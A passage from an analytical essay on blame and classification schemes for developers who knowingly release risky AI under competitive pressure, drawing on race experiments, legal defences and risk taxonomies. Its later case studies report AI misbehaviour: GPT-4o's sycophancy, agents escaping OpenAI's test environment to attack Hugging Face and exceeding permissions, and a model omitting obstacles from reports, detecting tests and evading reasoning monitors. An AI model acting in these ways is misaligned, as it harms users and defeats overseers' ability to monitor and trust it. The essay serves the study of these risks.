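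The players tended to copy each other. Among those who had just chosen Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this only when they explored the data afterwards, so the result needs to be replicated.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

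The experiment can't show how much difference a rival makes, because every player had one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt thousands of strangers, or less careful if somebody else suffered the damage.

Role-playing games are less controlled, but they include more of the politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent, and compete to develop AI that would change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did.

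When a team was about to release such a system, the person running the game almost always offered it the chance to delay for safety reasons, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Yet at least 39 of the sessions included people who worked, or were training to work, on AI or AI governance, and the teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, somebody usually cheated.

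However, some players paused development before AI reached that level so they could check that it was safe, and this often prevented a catastrophe. It may be much easier to agree to stop before anyone has a finished system than to keep a finished one unreleased.

The game is poor evidence that real executives would never delay. Its players go home after a few hours without facing prison, bankruptcy or their own deaths, and they know from the rules how to win. The designers also deliberately built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted.

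The reporting is also a problem because it relies on the recollections of three people who designed the game and ran the sessions, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their sessions are useful for showing how easily people who care about safety can talk themselves into a release, but not for estimating how often developers will do it.

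### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Competition doesn't always destroy safety. A drug company can make a great deal of money by being the first to sell a new treatment, but Carlsmith points out that this hasn't caused a race to the bottom, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised the "bottom" high enough. In most countries, a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed its trials, so skipping them would keep the drug off the market.

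*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how markets, liability and regulation push companies to make their products safer. Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy something else, and the company's reputation suffers. Liability makes the company pay for some of the harm. Regulation can inform customers and require safety measures that the company would not have paid for voluntarily.

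Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, a court or regulator takes 1.5 from any firm that releases an unsafe agent. Releasing alone is then worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 for waiting when the rival also waits. Releasing alongside the rival is worth 0.5, less than the 1 for waiting alone. Firm A should therefore wait whatever the rival does, without having to trust anyone.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think these pressures are probably weaker for AI than for other products. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, just as airline passengers can't inspect the flight software. Many people whom AI might harm aren't customers, so they can't punish a developer by buying from a competitor.

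Catastrophes pose another difficulty for liability because a firm can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. *Strategic Preemption* nevertheless argues that well-designed liability can discourage unsafe releases, even where the worst outcome is extinction. A developer releasing a system can't reliably separate the risk of a survivable disaster, which it would have to pay for, from the risk of one that nobody survives, so taking enough care to avoid the first also reduces the risk of the second.

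The drug comparison shows that a strong commercial incentive to be first doesn't make dangerous releases inevitable. But governments tightened drug regulation after disasters such as thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. They may not get the chance to learn from an AI catastrophe in the same way.

Being first may also be worth less than managers think. Askell and colleagues note that a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they cite work suggesting that this advantage is often larger than the advantage of being first. A developer that claims it had to release immediately should be able to show what it would have lost by waiting.

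Companies can also make waiting easier without a regulator. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the tables: both firms gain a lot if both wait, both lose a lot if both release, a firm that waits alone loses little, and a firm that releases alone gains little. The fifth is that the firms trust each other. In a stag hunt, managers who never asked their rival about a joint delay can hardly say they had no alternative.

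### Duress and necessity

Pressure can sometimes legally excuse or justify an act that would otherwise be a crime. Under the Model Penal Code, people can plead duress if someone used or threatened unlawful force against them or another person, and a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. Duress might excuse an engineer who released an agent at gunpoint. It wouldn't excuse Firm A's managers, because a rival that plans to launch a product in two months isn't threatening anyone with force or doing anything unlawful.

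Necessity, which the Code calls a choice of evils, applies when someone reasonably breaks a rule to avoid a greater harm than the one the law is meant to prevent. For example, a lost hiker may break into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Firm A falls far short of this test because it created an expected loss of $51 billion, nearly all of it to other people, to avoid losing at most $10 billion in revenue.

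Pressure can reduce blame even when it doesn't amount to a defence. Most people would judge a firm less harshly if waiting would have bankrupted it than if it would have lost a tenth of its sales, because fewer managers could have resisted the threat of bankruptcy. But this shouldn't reduce blame by much, because the firm's customers and neighbours never agreed to risk a catastrophe to spare its shareholders and employees a bankruptcy.

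### "A less careful rival would have done it anyway"

This excuse is the most interesting because it could make an otherwise reckless release responsible. Suppose Firm A's agent has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 3% chance of causing the same one. If Firm A could keep the rival's agent off the market by releasing its own, it would cut the risk by two thirds.

But it has to actually stop the rival. If both firms release, the world faces both risks, nearly 4% in total, which is worse than if Firm A had waited. Firm A reduces the overall risk only if

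chance that its release stops the rival > its own risk / the rival's risk

Here, Firm A's chance of stopping the rival must be more than one in three. If the rival's agent were no more dangerous than Firm A's, Firm A would have to be certain of stopping the rival just to break even.

An ordinary product launch seems unlikely to stop a competitor that is two months from finishing. It might well make the competitor hurry, as the race experiment and *Against racing to AGI* both suggest. The excuse makes more sense for a system so powerful that whoever had it first could prevent anyone else from building one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that superintelligence would be that powerful, but Firm A's managers have no reason to think their agent is.

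The managers also need good evidence about the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers who are willing to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. So a less careful developer probably exists, but that doesn't show that it is close to finishing or that its system is more dangerous. The same paper predicts that racing will increase secrecy, which would make both even harder to establish.

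If the managers had strong evidence that the rival was more dangerous and that their own release would stop the rival, they deserve little or no blame, even if they turn out to be wrong. If they only assumed this, they were reckless or negligent in making that assumption. The Model Penal Code doesn't let people plead necessity against a charge of recklessness if they were reckless in judging the act necessary.

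The excuse that rivals "would have done it anyway" is much weaker when a firm does not also claim to be safer than they are. It may be true, and if it is true of every competitor, the risk is structural, because stopping any one firm would not have prevented the disaster. But if the excuse cleared each firm, nobody would be to blame for something that all of them chose to do. The managers still knew about the risk and accepted it for money. Some developers have written conditions about rivals into their safety policies, which at least lets outsiders examine the excuse before a firm uses it.

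### Firms that helped to start the race

A person who joins a violent gang generally can't plead duress when the gang later orders them to commit a robbery. The Code rules out the defence for anyone who recklessly got into a situation where duress was likely. It similarly limits the necessity defence for people who recklessly created the emergency.

The same principle applies to races. Suppose that two years earlier, Firm A had rushed out another agent, boasted that it would beat the rival to the next one, and lobbied against a law that would have made both firms wait. By the time its managers read the 1% estimate, waiting might have been ruinous. But that doesn't excuse the earlier decisions, which the firm made when it had more freedom. If having no good alternative were always an excuse, firms would have a reason to put themselves in that position.

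It can be hard to say who started a race, since each competitor can usually point to something another did first. Investigators don't have to find a single culprit to ask whether the firm turned down a chance to slow the race, such as a rival's offer of a joint delay or a proposed safety standard. A manager who joined the firm last month may have a good excuse even if the firm has none.

### States at war

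A government at war has a better claim than a firm to have been forced. Its enemy is threatening it with force, and its citizens could lose their lives or their freedom if it is defeated. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, Firm A has an enmity of only about 0.09, because missing out on the revenue would cost it $10 billion of the $110 billion between its best and worst outcomes. A country facing conquest might honestly put its enmity close to 1. Governments also have no higher authority that can force both sides to wait, whereas firms can ask their government for a rule that binds their rivals too.

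This claim still has limits, because an AI catastrophe could harm neutral countries. Walzer allows a country to override the normal rules of war in a "supreme emergency", but only if the danger is imminent and horrifying. He thought Britain might have faced one when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany, but not when it kept bombing German cities after the danger had receded.

Governments can also be wrong about how close the enemy is. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, feared a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some worried until the first test was over. The United States had pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known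 Germany would fail to build one. Germany surrendered two months before the test, so the race with Germany could no longer justify any remaining risk, although the war with Japan continued.

Most competition between countries isn't war, and a government that only fears losing its technological lead is in much the same position as Firm A. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that scientists in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme put performance ahead of safety partly because they feared the United States would catch up. One of the programme's laboratories accidentally released anthrax in Sverdlovsk and killed Soviet citizens, whom the programme was supposed to protect.

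Firms sometimes claim to be racing on their country's behalf. This claim reduces their managers' responsibility only if the government knew about the defect and decided that the danger from abroad justified the risk. If nobody in government made that decision, the managers risked their country's safety on their own authority and remain responsible for doing so.

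## Choosing a classification scheme

Once investigators know what Firm A's managers knew, wanted and could have done, they still have to classify the disaster. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and found that writers often used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The eight schemes discussed here give Firm A's disaster seven different labels. The schemes were built for different purposes, and each label depends on different facts about the case.

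### Schemes that start with the people

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately. Their scheme is a decision tree modelled on fault tree analysis, a method that safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every way a system can fail. Firm A's case goes through it like this:

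1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". Firm A built the agent, so the answer is yes.
2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". An agent that earns $10 billion will probably change how many people work, so the answer is yes.
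3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". The managers had read the 1% estimate, so the answer is yes if 1% counts as substantial.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? They did not, so the harm is Type 4, "willful indifference". If they had, a last question would separate criminals (Type 5) from states (Type 6).

The third question is the one Firm A's lawyers would dispute. It is about expecting a risk, and an expected loss of $50 billion to other people is hard to call insubstantial, even if, as the lawyers could say, nobody expected a disaster. Managers who had honestly put the risk at 0.05% would have a much better claim to Type 3.

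Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with an invented company, X-corp. Its automated testing system learns that the company gains users when existing users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. Outside auditors find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing because the system is too opaque to analyse.

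X-corp harms its users every day, whereas Firm A takes a single gamble that will probably turn out well. Firm A's managers would also be horrified by a disaster, so "indifference" describes their actions better than their feelings. The remedies Critch and Russell propose for this type of harm still suit Firm A. They think it is mainly a problem for regulators, professional codes and laws, with some technical help from AI systems that auditors can understand.

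None of the tree's questions is about alignment. If Firm A's agent had been trying to help and had caused the same damage by mistake, the managers' answers and the label would have been the same.

An older decision tree works in much the same way but covers only AI that would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans. If Firm A's disaster would be that bad, the tree classifies its case as "voluntary" deployment. The classification depends on whether a single team built the system, and whether that team recognised how powerful it was, recognised that it was misaligned, and permitted its release. Unsafe races appear separately, as a social condition that makes dangerous releases of every kind more likely.

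This result depends on what the testers' 1% meant. If they had found the unwanted goal, the firm had recognised the misalignment. If they only thought the agent might have one, "unrecognised misalignment" fits better, although the tree has no branch for a team that knows the probability of misalignment but not whether it is present.

The paper that presents the tree gives three examples of why people might release such a system voluntarily: indifference to human survival, malice and confusion. In cases of confusion, a bad moral argument persuades developers who would normally care about human welfare to release the system. "A less careful rival would have done it anyway" could easily be such an argument.

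Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat the managers' case differently. Their main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, depending on whether people, AI systems or complex interactions bear primary responsibility. They also list "risk amplifiers", which make all three more likely and more severe. One is race dynamics. Another is indifference, which they define as knowingly accepting a risk to keep revenue or market position and distinguish from both accident and misuse.

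Firm A's disaster is therefore misalignment, amplified by indifference and a race. This description is fairly natural because it allows us to blame both the agent and the managers. The historical examples of indifference, the Ford Pinto and the tobacco industry, fit Firm A less well. The evidence for the usual Pinto story is weaker than its reputation suggests. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after their own research had shown that smoking caused cancer. Their executives could be practically certain that the product would kill many customers, so they belong one level of culpability above Firm A in the Model Penal Code.

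### Schemes that start with the AI

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, because each calls for different safeguards. They drop the loose word "knowingly" from their precise definition of misalignment, under which a system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse.

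An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. Shah and colleagues contrast this with an AI system that jokes about death without having been told the user is at a funeral. The reason for that harm lies outside the system, so the joke is a mistake. The unwanted goal of Firm A's agent lies inside the system, and nobody at the firm would endorse it, so the agent is misaligned.

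Whether a model is misaligned does not depend on what the managers knew. Shah and colleagues write that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, while the other three areas require examining how people use it. If one firm tests its agent thoroughly and finds nothing, and Firm A releases an identical agent after reading the 1% estimate, the two agents are equally misaligned.

Knowingly accepting the risk does not mean Firm A intends the harm, so the harm would stop counting as misalignment only if the firm came to endorse the reason for it. If a firm discovers that its agent flatters customers to keep them subscribed, and decides it likes the extra revenue, the flattery is no longer misalignment under the precise definition, although the customers are no better off.

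Misuse also has a narrow definition: a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Firm A is the developer, so its release cannot be misuse, however reckless it was. Even deliberately building an agent to wreck a rival's network would fall outside both misuse and misalignment, because the agent would be doing what its developer wanted. Shah and colleagues say their areas are not exhaustive, and a developer's own bad conduct seems to be one of the gaps.

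They come closest to the case of Firm A's managers when they discuss mistakes, which they think are unlikely to cause severe harm. The two main exceptions are AI that develops a harmful technology without realising the danger, and military use, where competitive pressure could lead to deployment "despite the risks". The military case is effectively a knowing release, but they treat it as a reason why mistakes might be severe, not as a separate kind of failure.

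Other schemes also give little weight to what the developer knew. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify "omnicides", events that kill all or almost all humans, first by whether they resulted from an intent to kill. They then divide the intended ones by whether the intent belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. A case that fits several categories goes in the first that applies in this order, which puts AI intent after every kind of human intent.

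Suppose Firm A's agent killed everyone. The managers did not mean to kill anybody, so the classification depends only on the agent's intent. This was intentional omnicide by AI if the agent killed people deliberately, and unintentional if they starved because it had covered the world's farmland with solar panels. The two can be hard to tell apart even in an invented story. In Critch and Tsimerman's example of an unintentional omnicide, machines kill human protesters "as pests" before most of the remaining people starve.

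Military cases get different labels. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims, following the legal doctrine of transferred intent. Byrnes's example of a war that kills everyone in the crossfire is therefore intentional omnicide by states. Critch and Russell's tree similarly classifies it as "state weaponization", because the generals intended the AI to harm someone. A government that released an unsafe weapon to keep up with an enemy would get that label too, even if, like Firm A, it did not want a global catastrophe.

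Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, worked from real cases. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on more than 200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses, and then checked the results against a random sample of 200 incidents. The scheme has six mechanisms:

| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
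|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer built the system to cause harm | AI failure: the system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results |
| AI misuse: a user causes harm against the developer's intentions | Failure of human oversight: a person who should have corrected the system did not |
| Attack on an AI system: a cyberattack makes the system cause harm | Integration harm: a working system causes harm because it does not suit its setting |

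Firm A's disaster is an AI failure. Hoffmann writes that developers generally don't expect such failures, and concludes from the recorded cases that either testing and risk management don't yet work well enough or companies don't carry them out properly. Firm A's tests worked quite well, but its managers read the result and released the agent anyway. Only the second explanation could apply, and only if risk management includes acting on test results.

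Hoffmann acknowledges that many incidents fall between the categories of intentional and unintentional harm, including some that result from "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". But outsiders rarely learn how a developer reached its decision, so Hoffmann treats unclear cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a fair rule for someone working from news reports, though anyone who uses the resulting counts to estimate how often developers behave recklessly will probably get too low a number.

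### Whether the rival would have caused it anyway

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe two common categories, accidents and misuse, and explain what they miss. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Misuse is unethical use of AI, most clearly when the motive is malicious. Firm A's disaster is an accident by this definition, although a strict reader might call the release itself misuse.

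"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" argues that the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last step before the harm. Its example is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but reducing the pressure on them would have helped too.

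Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a structural perspective, which starts from the assumption that changing one person's or company's behaviour would often leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

Shah and colleagues make this perspective one of their four areas and define it in two ways. In their summary, a harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. Whether Firm A's disaster qualifies depends on what its rival would have done if Firm A had not released its system.

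If the rival used the same faulty training method, its agent would probably have done the same damage two months later. Fixing or stopping Firm A's agent would only have delayed the disaster, so the harm was structural. But suppose the rival's agent had a separate 1% chance of causing a disaster. If Firm A had held back, there would have been a 99% chance of no disaster, so the harm was not structural, even if the race was just as fierce.

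This also shows that a risk can be structural even when the resulting harm is not. If each of ten developers independently takes a 1% risk of causing a disaster, stopping one of them lowers the overall chance of a disaster only from about 9.6% to 8.6%. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would expect such a small change. Yet if one developer's agent does cause a disaster, that developer could very probably have prevented it by waiting. Policymakers would therefore be right to worry about the race, but an investigator would also be right not to accept it as the guilty developer's excuse.

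Shah and colleagues' longer discussion defines structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. By this definition the disaster is probably not structural, whatever the rival would have done, because Firm A's managers had only two months and the agent may well have intended the damage. Anyone citing this scheme in a dispute about a race should therefore say which definition they are using.

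One way to classify such cases is by their main cause. Under this scheme, a failure is an accident if it was mostly due to incompetence, misuse if mostly due to malice, and structural if mostly due to incentives. A researcher who had written a guide to structural risk later doubted that this works, because it is unclear what "mostly" means. He thought it more useful to remember that failures often have a complicated mixture of all three causes.

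Firm A's case supports his view. The disaster needed both the defect and the release, so either an aligned agent or more patient managers would have removed nearly all the risk. The absence of a rival probably would have done so too. Misalignment, impatience and competition therefore can't be ranked by giving one of them a smaller share.

### Coding the same disaster twice

Slattery and colleagues, who work mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), needed a scheme that could hold everyone else's categories. They give each risk three codes for its cause:

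- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system caused the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the risk was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

Each code also has an "other" option. The entity code for Firm A should be "other", because Slattery and colleagues use it for risks that arise from human–AI interaction and not from either alone. They note that existing schemes rarely explain how such interactions work. They also use "other" for unclear cases, so the 21% of coded risks in this group are not all interaction risks.

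The intent code depends on whose goal the coder considers. The managers were pursuing revenue and did not expect a disaster, so from their point of view the code for Firm A is "other, unintentional, post-deployment". The agent, however, was pursuing its own goal and may have expected the damage. The definition of "intentional" is also broader than the ordinary one. A factory owner who knows that a profitable process will poison a river has caused an "expected outcome", so the pollution counts as intentional even if the owner regrets it.

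A second set of categories covers the kind of harm. Firm A's case fits two of the categories in the current version on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page. "Competitive dynamics" includes races that make developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" includes the agent's behaviour. It would be clearer to make two entries than one for the whole disaster, with the release listed under a human cause and the agent's actions under an AI cause.

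### Why the schemes disagree

| Scheme | First question | Firm A's disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Did someone use the AI unethically, or did it behave in an unintended way? | Accident, with structural causes |
| Older extinction tree | Did a single team build the system? | Voluntary deployment, with the race as a background condition |
| Critch and Russell | Is a unified group accountable for creating the technology? | Willful indifference |
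| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, has bad intent? | Misalignment, and perhaps also structural risk |
| Grey and Segerie | Who or what bears primary responsibility? | Misalignment, amplified by indifference and a race |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Did anyone intend to kill? | If everyone died: intentional omnicide by AI, or unintentional omnicide |
| Hoffmann | Was the harm intentional? | AI failure |
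| Slattery and colleagues | Did a human or an AI system cause the risk? | Other, unintentional, post-deployment |

We can better understand the reasons for these differences by changing one fact about Firm A at a time and seeing which labels change.

| Changed fact | New labels |
|---|---|
| The managers had good reason to think the agent was safe | Critch and Russell: worse than expected. Older tree: unrecognised misalignment. Grey and Segerie: misalignment without indifference. |
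| The agent was trying to help and made an error | Shah and colleagues: mistake. Grey and Segerie: accident. Critch and Tsimerman: unintentional omnicide. |
| The rival's agent would have caused the same disaster | Zwetsloot and Dafoe: structural risk. Shah and colleagues: structural risk as well as misalignment, under their first definition. |
| The managers wanted the harm | Critch and Russell: criminal weaponization. Hoffmann: harm by design. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and Grey and Segerie: misuse. Critch and Tsimerman: intentional omnicide by an institution. Slattery and colleagues: human, intentional. |

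How a case is classified depends on what the managers knew if the scheme sorts by accountability, and on the AI agent's motives if it sorts by the AI's behaviour. The existence of a rival firm matters only to people who are looking for a remedy and want to know whether changing one firm would be enough. Under almost every scheme, the classification changes if the managers wanted the harm, which may be why people find malicious cases much easier to classify than reckless ones.

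These groups overlap because most authors had remedies in mind. Shah and colleagues focus on the AI's behaviour because a hostile user and a hostile AI require different defences. Critch and Russell focus on accountability because it can help people find new risks and identify policies that might work. They point out that sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but teach us nothing.

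### Which scheme to use

Engineers should use Shah and colleagues' scheme, because they can use its labels to decide what kind of repair to try. If the agent lacked information, they can supply it, or pass the agent's actions through a separate system that checks their safety. If the agent is misaligned, they can ask whether the training rewarded the wrong behaviour or the agent learned an unintended goal that happened to fit the training. They can also monitor the agent and limit its access, assuming that some misalignment will remain. The scheme has no place to record that managers overruled the testers, so engineers at a firm like Firm A should record that separately.

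Incident investigators need a scheme that lets them compare hundreds of cases. The causal codes from MIT are a good choice, and the AI Incident Database already lists them alongside a taxonomy of AI goals, technologies and technical failures. Investigators should make separate entries for the system's behaviour and the release decision, and add Hoffmann's mechanism to the first. If they have the developer's internal documents, they should also record whether the release was knowing, reckless, negligent or innocent. An investigator who has read the test report and the minutes does not need to presume, as Hoffmann had to, that a harm was unintentional when the intent was unclear.

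Courts should not rely on any of the eight schemes. Critch and Russell's tree comes closest to a legal test, but its "willful indifference" category covers both a manager who knows that a product will certainly poison people and one who accepts a 1% risk. The Model Penal Code classes the first as knowledge and the second as recklessness, and the difference can affect the sentence. An expert witness can still testify that the agent was misaligned, which is evidence that the product was defective but not that the managers were innocent.

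Funders want to know what would reduce the risk, so they should start by asking, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, how much would change if one actor behaved differently. Grey and Segerie's amplifiers are a useful supplement because they cover the race and the managers even when the main label is misalignment. Funders should be wary of using label counts to judge risk. Slattery and colleagues found risks from interactions between AI systems in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed, but that figure reflects what authors chose to write about, not how likely the harm is. The incident records that Hoffmann used depend on journalists, who prefer dramatic cases. For a case like Firm A's, a funder will learn more by listing each change that would have prevented the disaster, such as six months of engineering or a rule that made both firms wait, and estimating what each would have cost.

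## Classifying actual release decisions by companies and states

Real cases are less clear-cut than Firm A's and, so far, much smaller. None of the cases below was a catastrophe, although the Patriot missile's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 killed three people and one lawsuit blames ChatGPT for a death. The cases show what companies and armies did with worrying evidence when waiting had drawbacks, but they can't show how likely a race is to end in a global disaster. In each case, an investigator has to ask what people knew, whether they wanted the harm, whether a repair or a delay would have prevented it, and how much pressure they faced from competitors.

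### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and found within days that the new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in a million of them into a serious mistake, about 500 people would have been harmed.

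OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce answers that score higher. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

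Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet the company had no pre-launch test for it. Managers gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

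If this account is accurate, the managers were negligent but not reckless. They did not know about the defect, and a tester's feeling that something is off is much vaguer than an estimate of 1%. But they knew that this kind of defect was possible and hadn't tested for it. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the experts. The user trials were especially weak evidence, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked the result by the same measure, so the check was likely to miss the fault that the training had caused.

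OpenAI's sycophantic update was misaligned by almost any definition, because the company did not want the sycophancy. It wanted people to like the update, and flattery is one way to be liked, but the update would have been a complete success if people had liked it for better reasons. OpenAI's published rules for its models also discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

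Either a better-trained model or a delay would have prevented the harm from this update but not ended sycophancy in GPT-4o, since OpenAI only restored the previous version. Sherwood News later carried a report that the company was retiring GPT-4o because its sycophancy was hard to control.

OpenAI's account shows little sign of competitive pressure. The update was routine, the company had already released five major ones since the previous May, and a few more weeks of testing would probably have done it little harm. The case therefore combines misalignment with human negligence, but it is a poor example of a knowing release in a race. To OpenAI's credit, its managers acted quickly once they recognised the problem on a Sunday. They changed the model's instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. Boeing and its regulator, by contrast, kept the 737 MAX flying for more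 than four months after the first crash.

This verdict's main weakness is that it relies on OpenAI's own account of its state of mind. Investigators may soon have better evidence. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have demanded the company's records on sycophancy. If those records include a message from a tester who named the problem, they could show that the managers were reckless.

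Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a more serious accusation about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In it, a bereaved parent alleges that OpenAI feared it was falling behind, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled the safety team and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. The complaint also quotes an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them yet. If they are true, the launch resembles Firm A's much more closely than the update does. It would still differ in that Firm A's managers had read a bad result, while OpenAI's would have cut short the tests that might have produced one.

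The same complaint suggests that OpenAI wanted an "empathetic" chatbot because it would keep people engaged. If the company knowingly preferred a model that agreed with people too readily, the sycophancy would not count as misalignment under the Google DeepMind definition.

### Agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests

In a more recent case at OpenAI, in July 2026, hundreds of agents running on the company's experimental models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. This case did not involve a release.

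California sued OpenAI over this in November 2026. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

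The attorney general contrasts this explanation with "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. Lawyers have good reason to resist a story in which nobody at the company is to blame, but the agents could have been doing something OpenAI did not want and OpenAI could also have been reckless in how it tested them. If the allegations are true, the case is both misalignment and human failure. How much OpenAI knew is the least certain part, since "ignored or missed" could mean that it knowingly took a risk or that it overlooked one. The complaint also blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but this claim about the company's priorities falls well short of showing that a rival left it no choice.

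The case also exposes a weakness in the story of Firm A, where the agent is harmless while it stays in the laboratory. If an agent can escape during testing, then waiting six months to repair it is also risky. Firm A's managers would need to answer for how they contained the agent and how closely they monitored it, as well as the decision to release it. They would also need to answer for whether they should have built it before they could contain or monitor it properly.

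OpenAI has since worked on the defect. It built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks, which may lead them to exceed their permissions. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards that protect the public version, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. That is a large improvement in a behaviour that had already caused real damage. But OpenAI designed the test after the attack, so the results are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

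### GPT-6.2 Astra and the seriousness of a known flaw

Every large AI model has known flaws, and its developer usually publishes a list of them. If any known flaw made a release a human failure, every release would be one. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a useful test case for deciding which releases should count.

OpenAI's system card disclosed that, in two tests, the model failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The model also showed more signs of detecting when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. However, it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests.

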